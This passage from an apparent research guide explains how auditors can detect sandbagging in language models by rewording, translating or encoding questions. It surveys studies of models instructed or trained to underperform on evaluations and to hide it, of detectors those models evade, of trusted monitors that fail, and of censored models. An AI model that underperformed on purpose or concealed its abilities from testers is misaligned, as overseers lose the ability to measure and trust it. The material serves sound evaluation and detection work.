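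*RoParQ* (2025) built a dataset of paraphrased questions from four established benchmarks and found that larger models usually answer paraphrases of the same question more consistently, although gaps remain. Fine-tuning small models to answer paraphrases identically made some of them as consistent as much larger ones. Consistency therefore depends partly on training, and a more consistent model does not necessarily know more.

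*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that accuracy fell under paraphrase and suggests that models may be relying on surface patterns. A model that saw a test question and its answer during training may recall the answer more easily from the original wording than from a paraphrase. Such memorisation lowers scores after rewording, so it cannot explain a recovery, though it can hide one. The study also notes that the machine-written paraphrases sometimes added or left out information, so the model that rewrote the questions caused part of the measured changes.

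### Changing the answer format

A question can keep its content but require a different kind of answer. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of the same question. The cell-culture problem could require a number, a choice between 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, or a judgement of whether the statement "there are 8,000 cells after 12 hours" is true.

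The score will change even if the model's knowledge does not, because some formats reward guessing. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest will score about 40% on open-ended questions, 55% with four options and 70% on true-or-false questions. The usual correction for guessing is

knowledge = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where s is the score and k is the number of options. For a score of 55% with four options, this gives (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40%, so the 15-point rise would not be a recovery at all. The correction is too small if the model can rule out some options, since its guesses will then succeed more than a quarter of the time.

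Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question is more informative than adding them, because removal should lower an honest model's score, and a rise would need another explanation. One possibility is that the familiar multiple-choice layout had served as a cue that the model was being evaluated.

Another possibility is faulty grading. If a program looks for a single letter and the model writes "The answer is 8,000", the program may mark a correct answer as wrong. An open-ended version with a more flexible grader would then appear to recover knowledge the model had already shown. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* warns that such evaluation design choices can affect how robust a model appears. The auditor can check by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong in the original format.

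### Facts a model holds but does not state

A model sometimes fails to produce a fact it has stored, even after many attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to the information in their internal states. For each of about 1,700 short factual questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing.

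They then ranked the candidate answers in several ways. The external rankings used only the model's visible word probabilities, such as the probability of producing a given answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal ranking used a small classifier trained on separate questions to predict from the model's intermediate computations whether an answer is right. In both cases, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer ranked higher.

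One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The model Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of about 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The model was more likely to produce the correct answer in three of these pairs, while the internal classifier ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. The model never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

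Averaged over the three models and four question types, the internal ranking showed 40% more knowledge than the best external one. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced that answer.

Nobody had trained these models to conceal facts such as who made a bus or wrote a book, so a gap between a model's internal knowledge and its answers can arise without any motive to conceal. The finding is limited evidence about paraphrase. A classifier that picks out the right answer shows only that the model can recognise it, which is a weaker ability than recall. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording per question, so another wording might have produced some of the missing answers.

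Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did vary the wording, and tested much stronger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and put ten questions about each to 13 models, collecting eight responses per question. They distinguish between a fact that a model has *encoded* and one that it *knows*:

- encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E,
- known: g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q,

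where g(q) is the share of gradable responses to q that are correct. The set E contains two tasks that show the model the original passage up to the missing name. The set Q contains four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, one direction asks where Oasis first played and the other asks which band first played there.

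GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. When models could reason first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Failures were most common with obscure facts and with questions that reversed the order of the original text. The models answered reversed questions as well as direct ones when they only had to recognise the answer among several options.

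A fact counted as unknown if a model failed even one of the four questions, so these percentages do not mean that the models failed a quarter to a third of ordinary questions. The passage may also have helped a model narrow down the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that a model could not guess from the context.

Even so, the result matters for audits, because an honest model may fail a bare question but answer correctly when an auditor rewrites it in the style of an encyclopedia entry. The effect is likely to be strongest on obscure topics, including many specialised areas of biology, so the control topic should be about as obscure as the suspect one. The model should also have the same opportunity to reason in both forms of the question.

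### Exam questions in casual words

Paraphrase can test a more specific idea if the auditor chooses the wording to remove a suspected cause of the low score. James Sullivan (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, did this for models that underperform when a question looks like part of an evaluation. Sullivan rewrote each question in a formal style suited to a test and in a casual style that a chat user might write. For the cell-culture problem, the two versions might be:

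- "State the number of cells present after 12 hours in a culture of 500 cells with a doubling time of 3 hours."
- "got 500 cells in a dish n they double every 3 hrs, how many after 12?"

The questions came from the biosecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge. Sullivan made both versions open-ended because, in early trials, answer options made strong models suspect they were being evaluated even when the wording was casual. The casual version was a rewrite of the formal one, to limit changes in meaning.

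Sullivan ran five trials on each of three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 200 questions per trial.

| Trial | Told to underperform on evaluations | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Formal baseline | No | Formal |
| Casual baseline | No | Casual |
| Formal sandbagging | Yes | Formal |
| Casual sandbagging | Yes | Casual |
| Casual sandbagging with notice | Yes | Casual, after a notice that the question belongs to an evaluation |

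In the three sandbagging trials, the model had instructions to answer wrongly if a question looked like part of a developer's pre-release testing, to answer correctly if it looked like an ordinary user's question, and not to reveal that it was doing this.

In the sandbagging trials, all three models showed an accuracy gap of at least 50% between formal and casual questions. The gap was negligible by comparison in the baseline trials, so style alone did not cause it. GPT-5.2 scored the same on casual questions with the sandbagging instruction as without it. A notice identifying the casual questions as a test cut accuracy on them by at least 50%. The models were therefore able to underperform on casual questions, but had mostly not taken them for a test before the notice.

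Chance cannot plausibly explain such large effects. If a score fell from 80% to 40%, with 200 questions in each form, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. The informal spelling also makes a false recovery less likely, because Romanou and colleagues found that typos usually lower an honest model's score.

Sullivan left refusals out of the accuracy figures and reported separately how often each model answered. The figures for the two forms may therefore cover different questions. Comparing only the questions answered in both forms would avoid this problem.

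The main weakness is that Sullivan told the models to tie their accuracy to how test-like a question looked and then measured whether they had done so. The experiment shows that casual wording can get past that rule and that the comparison detects when this happens. It does not show whether a model that learned during training to underperform would follow the same rule, and Sullivan acknowledges that the method might work less well on one. The instruction also covered all kinds of evaluation, whereas a real model might hide one narrow ability. Sullivan only spot-checked the questions, so some pairs may contain errors.

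### Looking for inconsistency

A model that underperforms on every version of a question will never produce a recovery. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026) therefore look for inconsistency among the answers. Their method, Cross-Context Consistency or C³, appears in *Same Question, Different Lies*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. It requires only the model's answers, with no access to its internal states and no examples of sandbagging to learn from. In its simple form, it works as follows:

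1. Write several paraphrases of a question.
2. Collect the model's answer to each one.
3. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Measure the distance between the embeddings and take the average.
5. Flag the model if the average is unusually high.

The distance between two embeddings u and v is the cosine distance,

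d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If three answers are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40 apart, their average distance is 0.30.

The method assumes that real confusion is consistent. A model that cannot handle doubling might calculate the growth of the cell culture as a steady 500 cells every three hours and answer 2,500 to every paraphrase. A model that can get the correct answer, 8,000, but is underperforming on purpose has to make up a mistake each time. It might answer 4,000 to one version and 16,000 to the next, then respond that another lacks necessary information. In the lay summary of *Same Question, Different Lies*, Lin and colleagues compare such a model to an employee who underperforms to avoid extra work. The employee has to keep deciding where to hold back and does so inconsistently, while a colleague who is really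 struggling fails at the same tasks every time.

C³ compares answers only with one another, so it needs no answer key. This is useful for open-ended tasks where experts disagree or marking is expensive. Lin and colleagues tested it on models they had instructed or fine-tuned to sandbag, including some in more naturalistic settings, and report that it gave a useful signal where other methods without access to model internals failed.

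In a companion study, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin and colleagues trained a detector on the embeddings of honest and deceptive answers. It caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model.

The detector had learned to recognise which model had written an answer. If one model supplies most of the honest examples and another most of the deceptive ones, a detector can score well just by telling the models apart. Such detectors were also very accurate at separating one model's honest answers from another's, although neither set contained any deception.

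They found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model the auditor trusts rates how suspicious another model's answers are. The monitor tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66. A model that was simply bad at a topic would therefore attract suspicion.

In the same study, consistency checking caught 67% of the sandbagging and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases. Lin and colleagues conclude in the companion study that the problem remains open, and the numbers fit that conclusion better than the lay summary of *Same Question, Different Lies*, which describes C³ as reliable. If 100 of 1,000 cases involved sandbagging, the method would correctly flag 67 and wrongly flag 45, so about 60% of its warnings would be right. If only 10 did, it would correctly flag about 7 and wrongly flag about 50, so only about one warning in eight would be right.

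### Whether real confusion is consistent

Evidence from honest models only partly supports the assumption behind C³. It fits the larger models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested at low temperature, since Llama-3.3-70B was consistently wrong on 18% of questions and inconsistently wrong on only 1%. It does not fit Llama-3-8B, because most of that model's wrong answers were unstable even though the wording never changed. It also does not fit a model that guesses blindly, which has no stable misunderstanding to repeat.

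An honest model that half knows a topic will also look less consistent than one that knows it well or not at all. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that two independent attempts differ in correctness is 2p(1 − p). This is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 50%, when p is one half. An honest model that scores 50% on the suspect topic and 90% on the control topic should therefore be somewhat less consistent on the suspect topic. The companion study recommends controlling for correctness, which the auditor can do here by choosing control questions on which the model scores about as well as on the suspect topic.

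Long answers are harder to compare because two honest explanations can reach the same conclusion with different examples and at different lengths. Their embeddings may be further apart than those of two short answers that give different numbers. Asking for a short final answer reduces this variation, but it may also remove some of the detail in which a pretending model would contradict itself.

A low C³ score does not rule out deliberate underperformance, because a model can feign inability consistently. A model that always says it does not know, or always makes the same mistake, will give nearly identical answers to every paraphrase. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their password-locked models to imitate a weaker model, so the locked models' answers could be about as consistent as the weaker model's. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that models trained to underperform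 could evade detection methods that use only their outputs.

A high score can also come from safeguards. If a model refuses two paraphrases of a harmless biology question and answers three, the distance between the refusals and the answers will be large. The auditor should remove open refusals before calculating the average and report them separately, as Sullivan did.

An auditor can estimate how much of the inconsistency comes from the wording by asking each paraphrase several times. If answers to different paraphrases are 0.30 apart on average and repeated answers to the same paraphrase are 0.28 apart, most of the inconsistency is ordinary randomness. If repeated answers are only 0.05 apart, the wording has a real effect. A model that makes up a new mistake on every attempt would also vary between repeats, so subtracting that variation can hide the behaviour that C³ is meant to detect.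 The auditor should therefore report both figures for the suspect and control topics, and the same figures for a reference model of similar accuracy.

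## Translation into another language

Translation changes almost all of the text the model reads, so it can restore performance when no paraphrase does. It can also raise or lower an honest model's score for several ordinary reasons, and an auditor needs to know the direction of each effect before interpreting a recovery.

### What changes for the model

Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a language with less training text may be split into several. The English word "cells" and its Hindi or Japanese equivalent usually share no tokens. A model that has learned in training to avoid particular tokens may not need any of them to answer in another language.

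Translation also changes which training documents a question resembles. This matters little for questions about exponential growth, which textbooks in every major language explain, but more for questions about a regional politician or a local factory, because the training data may contain the relevant facts in only one language.

Developers also train models to refuse more thoroughly in some languages than in others. Yet models can refuse harmless questions more often in other languages than in English. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, found that GPT-4o openly refused none of its 400 questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Newer models refused far less, and Gemini-3-Flash never did. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), three models declined the question "Is it ethical to genetically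 modify humans?" when it was in Norwegian but not when it was in English.

### Which way the score should move

Most models do best in English, which makes up the largest part of their training text, and do worse in languages with less training text. The expected effect of a translation therefore depends on the source and target languages and the topic.

| Translation | Expected change in an honest model | A rise would be |
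|---|---|---|
| English into a language with little training text | Clear fall | Surprising |
| English into another major language | Little change or a small fall | Somewhat surprising |
| English into the main language of the sources on the topic | Possible rise | Ordinary |
| A language with little training text into English | Clear rise | Ordinary |

Suppose an auditor translates questions from English into Swahili. The score on the suspect topic rises from 40% to 55%, while the score on the control topic falls from 71% to 58%. The difference in differences is 15 − (−13) = 28 points. If nothing were lowering the English score on the suspect topic, the model would have to know that topic better in Swahili, even though it handles a comparable topic worse in that language. This is possible if the suspect topic is East African history, but hard to believe if it is cell biology.

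### Facts that stay in one language

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, measured how often a model can use a fact from one language when it answers in another. They built their test as follows:

1. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and had at least 100 views in 2023.
2. A language model wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human checkers removed questions about general knowledge and clarified names that foreign readers might not recognise.
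3. They translated each question into the other 11 languages by machine, and people checked the results. This gave 384 questions in 12 versions each, or 4,608 in total.
4. Each model answered from memory, and another model graded the answers with the relevant passage in front of it.

One such fact is that the actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Of the 12 Wikipedias, only the German one had an article about Meister.

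The *overall* score is the share of all versions for which the model answers correctly both in that version's language and in the original one. The *transfer* score is

P(correct in the other language | correct in the original language).

Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the original language, which the last column shows.

| Model | Overall | Transfer | Accuracy in the original language |
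|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

If an auditor asked these questions first in translation and then in the original language, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score could appear to rise from about 42% to 64%, even though the model had hidden nothing. That matches the 22-point rise in the earlier cell-biology example. The true rise would be somewhat smaller, because the overall score excludes questions that the model answers correctly only in translation.

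Goldman and colleagues chose facts with a single home language, so the effect would be much smaller on most topics. If one question in ten concerned such a fact, the effect would account for about two of the 22 points. The auditor can estimate the proportion of such questions by checking where the main sources on the topic were published.

A shared script greatly helps a model carry correct answers from one language to another. Of the questions Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in Portuguese, it answered only 23.5% correctly in Japanese. From German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet, the rate was 100%, though the test contains only 16 German questions, so this is weak evidence. Transfer also depends on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi to other languages and 59.6% from other languages to Hindi.

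Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily transfer them across languages much better. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about seven points.

Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Naming the original language raised its transfer score from 62.3% to 70.0%, and supplying the passage in that language raised it to 96.0%. The model could therefore understand the questions and write the answers, but had difficulty mainly with recall. An auditor can likewise name the language by telling the model, in English, that the topic's sources are mainly German. If the model then answers correctly, a gap in recall between languages is a more likely explanation for its earlier errors than deliberate underperformance. However, the hint also makes a German name a better guess, so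 a correct answer may not show recall.

The transfer scores probably exaggerate the loss through regression to the mean, because they include only questions the model had answered correctly in the original language. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts a model cannot recall directly, so current models that reason at length may lose less.

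### One internal language or several

A model might store each fact once, in a form shared by all languages, or it might store partly separate knowledge for each language. How it stores facts partly determines how surprising it is when performance recovers under translation. Researchers disagree about which kind of storage models use and how to find out.

Much of the dispute concerns whether models work internally in English. A common way to investigate is the *logit lens*, which applies the last step of the model's computation too early. If h is the model's internal state partway through, the logit lens calculates

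p = softmax(W h),

where W is the matrix that normally turns the final state into a score for every token, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. If a model is translating a French word into Turkish and p favours the English word, English may be serving as a bridge. Earlier work by Wendler and colleagues found such signs in Llama-2, a model trained mainly on English.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same internal states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens showed the most English. The *tuned lens*, which adds a learned correction for each layer, pointed more towards the languages of the task. The third method compares a state with the typical states of each language, without decoding it into words. It showed less English and an earlier mixing of languages. English was a strong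 competitor in Llama-2-7B, weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different aspect of the computation and that none directly reveals a single internal language.

If a model's knowledge is shared across languages, an honest model should lose a little accuracy when it reads and writes a language it knows less well, and almost never gain any. A rise in accuracy would therefore be strong evidence of an obstacle in the original language. But training that suppressed the shared concept would lower the score in every language, so translation would recover nothing. The same should hold if the model processes other languages through English, except that the loss in those languages should be larger.

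If a model's knowledge is partly separate between languages, English and German versions of a question test partly different things. A model may fail in English and succeed in German because it learned the fact only from German text, in which case both scores would be accurate.

The ECLeKTic results fit neither extreme, since the best models carried over about two thirds of their correct answers. An auditor has to measure how well the particular model transfers comparable facts rather than infer it from theory.

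### A secret word in twenty languages

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested translation on a model with a known secret. They trained Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, in this case "gold", without saying it. A typical hint was that the word is both a metal and a colour.

They then tried 20 languages, sometimes asking in English for the word in another language and sometimes writing the question itself in that language. The model kept refusing in both cases.

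Removing the refusal by other means was not enough in English either, because the model then usually named a wrong word, such as "secret". It revealed the secret word far more often when it no longer refused and also had to give the word in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues hypothesise that training strongly suppressed the English token for "gold" but left the concept and its names in other languages intact. They describe the effect as an artefact of how they trained this particular model. Their logit-lens readings offer some support for the hypothesis. While the model was giving an English hint, the most likely tokens in its middle layers included words for gold in Turkish, Russian, Chinese and Portuguese.

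The model therefore had two obstacles, and translation removed only one. An auditor who used only translation would have seen it fail in 20 languages and might have concluded that there was no secret, although the refusals in the transcripts would have been a reason to doubt that conclusion.

The experiment tested a small model that withholds a single word, so the token effect may not carry over to a whole subject, where a correct answer can use many different words. It still shows why an auditor should vary the language of the answer separately from the language of the question. The Norwegian study above does this with four conditions: English or Norwegian questions, each with English or Norwegian answers. If the score rises whenever the answer is in Norwegian, the obstacle probably affects what the model writes. If it rises whenever the question is in Norwegian, the obstacle probably depends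 on what the model reads.

### Censored topics in Chinese-developed models

Political censorship is a more natural test, because independent sources establish the facts and the developer has a known reason to suppress them. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or social stability. Such censorship is conditional underperformance with a fairly clear cause, but it is not sandbagging in the strict sense because it applies to everyday use.

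The censored models have at least some of the missing knowledge. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested models from the Chinese Qwen3 family on 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but were sometimes correct. Over ten responses per question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the relevant facts. After further training on honest answers about subjects unrelated to the censored topics, it gave 73%, so it must have learned the additional facts before that training. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that had produced inaccurate answers in an earlier test, so the 26% is not a typical rate. Their published examples are in English, so asking in English did not prevent the false answers.

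Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared Chinese and English by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese-developed models refused between 10% and 60% of them, and the other five refused less than 3%. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between the two groups of models, so most of the gap between the groups remained when the questions were in English.

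Pan and Xu's language comparison counts refusals, so it does not show how many correct answers were recovered by switching languages. Some of the wrong answers would have looked like ignorance in a graded test. For example, one Chinese-developed model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

Changing the topic was more informative than changing the language. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two groups of developers shrank considerably, which weakens the explanation that the Chinese models were simply less capable. Pan and Xu caution that their observational study cannot prove that regulation caused the difference.

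Other studies suggest that the suppression depends more on the subject than on the language. Noels and colleagues asked their questions about political figures in six languages. The Chinese-developed models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese, but they refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that censorship in the newer DeepSeek-R1 also persists across languages.

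Translation may change only how a model fails. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. When the requests were in Chinese, models tended to deflect rather than openly refuse. An auditor who translated such requests from Chinese into English might therefore see deflections become open refusals, with no increase in correct answers. The study covered requests for political help, so models may respond differently to factual questions.

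Models whose developers had no reason to censor also answer Chinese and English prompts differently. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models that process both images and text. All nine, including those from outside China, gave answers 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points closer to the Chinese state's framing when prompted in Chinese than in English.

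Training data is a likely cause. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when the prompt used Simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, but not when it used Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The same question can be written in either script, but models learn the two scripts from different bodies of text. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that information controlled by China reaches American models through their training data, although the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the models.

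An auditor who only compared Chinese with English would therefore miss suppression that is present in both languages, and might also suspect developers who had suppressed nothing.

The software around a model, such as a content filter, can also cause failures. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the company's online service, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. DeepSeek publishes the model, so an auditor can run it on their own computers without the company's filter and see which failures remain.

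### Controls for a translation test

The auditor should translate the control topic as well as the suspect one. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) shows how to set up such a comparison. It compared DeepSeek's moral judgements with those of Western models on three sets of scenarios: sensitive ones in Mandarin, neutral ones in Mandarin, and the sensitive ones in English. The difference between the models was largest for sensitive scenarios in Mandarin, so neither the language nor the subject could explain it alone. That analysis was exploratory and used ratings that have no correct answer, but the same design works for factual questions.

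The suspect topic and the control topic should also have their main sources in the same languages. If the suspect topic is silkworm breeding, which has a large Japanese literature, tea growing would be a better control than cheese making. With cheese making as the control, translation into Japanese could improve performance on the suspect topic alone, simply because the model may have learned more about it from Japanese text.

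Using several languages helps because different causes should produce different patterns.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rise only in the main language of the sources, or in languages that share its script | The model learned the facts in that language |
| Rise in every language except English | An obstacle tied to English words or tokens |
| Rise mainly where training text is scarce, with fewer refusals | Uneven refusal training |
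| No rise in any language | Ignorance, or suppression of the concept itself |

French, Indonesian, Japanese and Swahili would make a useful set because they differ in script, language family and amount of training text. The auditor should choose the languages in advance and correct for multiple comparisons.

A translation can be accurate and still sound odd. *CSSBench* (2026) found that literal Chinese translations of some English safety questions read like survey items, so a refusal might be a reaction to the artificial wording. Poor translations usually make questions harder and so hide a recovery, but a good translation can create a false recovery by revealing the answer. For example, "Which organ does hepatitis affect?" doesn't reveal the answer in English, but a common German word for hepatitis is *Leberentzündung*, literally "liver inflammation". Grammatical gender can also reveal the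 answer to a multiple-choice question if only one option agrees with the article before the gap.

The checkers for ECLeKTic expanded "Ambev" to "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev" so that readers elsewhere would understand the question. An auditor who adds a clarification like this to a translation has to add it to the original too, or the translation will contain extra information.

The grading must also be equally strict in both languages. A program that searches for "Tobias Meister" will reject the same name in Japanese characters, while a lenient grader with weak Japanese may accept a vague answer. A fluent speaker should mark a sample of answers in each language without knowing which topic is under suspicion.

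## Encoding the question

Translation gives the model a question in another language it has learned. Encoding gives it text that it has to undo before it can read the question at all. For the letter-shifted cell-culture problem, which begins "B dvmuvsf pg 500 dfmmt epvcmft fwfsz 3 ipvst", the model has to:

1. move each letter back one place to recover the English,
2. work out that four doublings turn 500 cells into 8,000,
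3. put the answer back into code, if the auditor asks for that, so that "eight thousand" becomes "fjhiu uipvtboe".

An error at any step spoils the answer. A model that decodes "epvcmft" as "triples" and then calculates perfectly will answer 40,500.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that a model decodes 80% of questions correctly and knows the answers to 70%. If the two are independent and the model never guesses, the share of encoded questions it should answer correctly is

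0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The model should score 70% on plain text, which needs no decoding. If it scores only 30%, ignorance cannot be the reason, because an honest model that knew just 30% of the answers would score about 24% on the encoded questions.

The two chances may not be independent, because long questions can be harder both to decode and to solve. But however the failures overlap, a model with these abilities will decode and correctly answer between 50% and 70% of the questions, far above 30%. If the model must also encode its answers, and does so correctly 90% of the time, the expected score falls from 56% to about 50%.

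An experiment in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) provides data to check this arithmetic. The researchers inserted an invisible character after every visible one in a set of school maths problems, a method meant to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B scored 94% on the clean problems and 43% on the altered ones. The researchers then sorted its responses by whether the model had first written out a clean copy of the problem.

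| What the model wrote first | Share of responses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A correct clean copy | 22% | 93% |
| A faulty clean copy | 45% | 28% |
| No copy | 33% | 33% |

When the model copied a problem correctly, it did about as well as on clean problems, so nearly all the loss came from decoding. Multiplying the 22% rate of correct copies by 94% accuracy gives a predicted score of 21%. The actual score was about twice that, because the model often understood problems it had not copied correctly. When the researchers told the model to remove the noise first, correct copies rose to 82%. The same calculation then gives 77%, but the model scored only 66%.

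The product is therefore only a rough guide, and in this experiment it was off by 22 points in one direction and 11 in the other. An auditor can more safely assume that an honest model should not do better on encoded questions than on plain-text ones.

### What altered text costs

In *CryptoX*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) put five or ten words of each question into a made-up code and gave the model the code table. The next table shows some of the scores on maths problems and multiple-choice general-knowledge questions.

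| Model | Maths, no code | Maths, 5 words | Maths, 10 words | Knowledge, no code | Knowledge, 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97% | 90% | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 79% | 70% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 76% | 48% | 36% | 86% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 7% | 3% | 66% | 27% |

With the same code, o1 lost about an eighth of its maths score and Llama lost almost all of its score. The three stronger models lost much less on the knowledge questions, where the answer options and the words left in plain text may be enough to find the answer. Most models also did better when they decoded the question in one turn and answered it in the next. Combining the steps therefore adds a difficulty that the simple product leaves out.

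Zhuo and colleagues found similar differences between models. Inserting invisible characters cut Qwen3-30B's score from 96% to 58%, even with its reasoning mode on, but cut DeepSeek-Reasoner's only from 94% to 89%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, Qwen3-30B scored 2% and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 71%.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 90.8% of their performance when given text one character at a time. An encoded word like "dvmuvsf" also breaks into unfamiliar fragments, but most of the drop in performance on encoded questions must come from having to work out what the characters stand for.

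*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced terms in the rules of 35 games with substitutes such as random strings and dictionary words, then asked models to predict the state of play after several moves. Scores fell only mildly. Random strings did the least harm and ordinary dictionary words the most, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules. An auditor who wants a codeword for "cells" should therefore choose a meaningless one.

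In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered the spelling of the foreign language in puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad while keeping every pattern that a solver needs. The best models' scores fell from about 59% to 48%. Decoding accounts for only part of this drop, because the new spelling also stopped models from using what they already knew of the language. When the essential information was removed from the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered about 7% of the harder-to-guess questions correctly in the original spelling, but only 1% in the altered one. In a trial with 172 people, the altered spelling lowered human performance by 5.7%.

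Khouja and colleagues also found that some altered spellings raised scores on a few puzzles, so the earlier warning about reporting the best of many versions applies to codes too.

### Common codes and rare ones

Models decode some codes much better than others, partly because of how often each appears in their training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that a system trained to predict the next word should do better on common tasks than rare ones, and better when the correct output is likely text. Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places, are a good test of this because a shift of 12 is much rarer than a shift of 13 but no more complicated. People in online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in tutorials on codes, according to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*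 (2024).

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version of o1, an early model trained to reason at length. The model decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden text was likely, but did worse on 12 when the text was less likely. Even when its accuracy was equal, it needed far more reasoning for 12, the rarer shift. Across shift-cipher texts, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely to 92% for the most likely.

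The letter-shifted doubling problem is an easy case because it uses a common shift and everyday words. A question full of enzyme names would be harder to decode, because the model tends to substitute more likely wording. The control questions should therefore contain words about as rare as those in the suspect questions.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured decoding alone. Each model saw three examples of a cipher and had to infer the rule and decode a new text. The average covers nine ciphers, four of which are in the table. Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, while Vigenère uses a keyword to change the shift from letter to letter.

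| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash | Text reversed | Vigenère | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 75% | 64% | 2% | 45% |
| o1 | 60% | 79% | 15% | 7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 59% | 11% | 0.4% | 26% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% | 3% | 25% | 1% | 9% |
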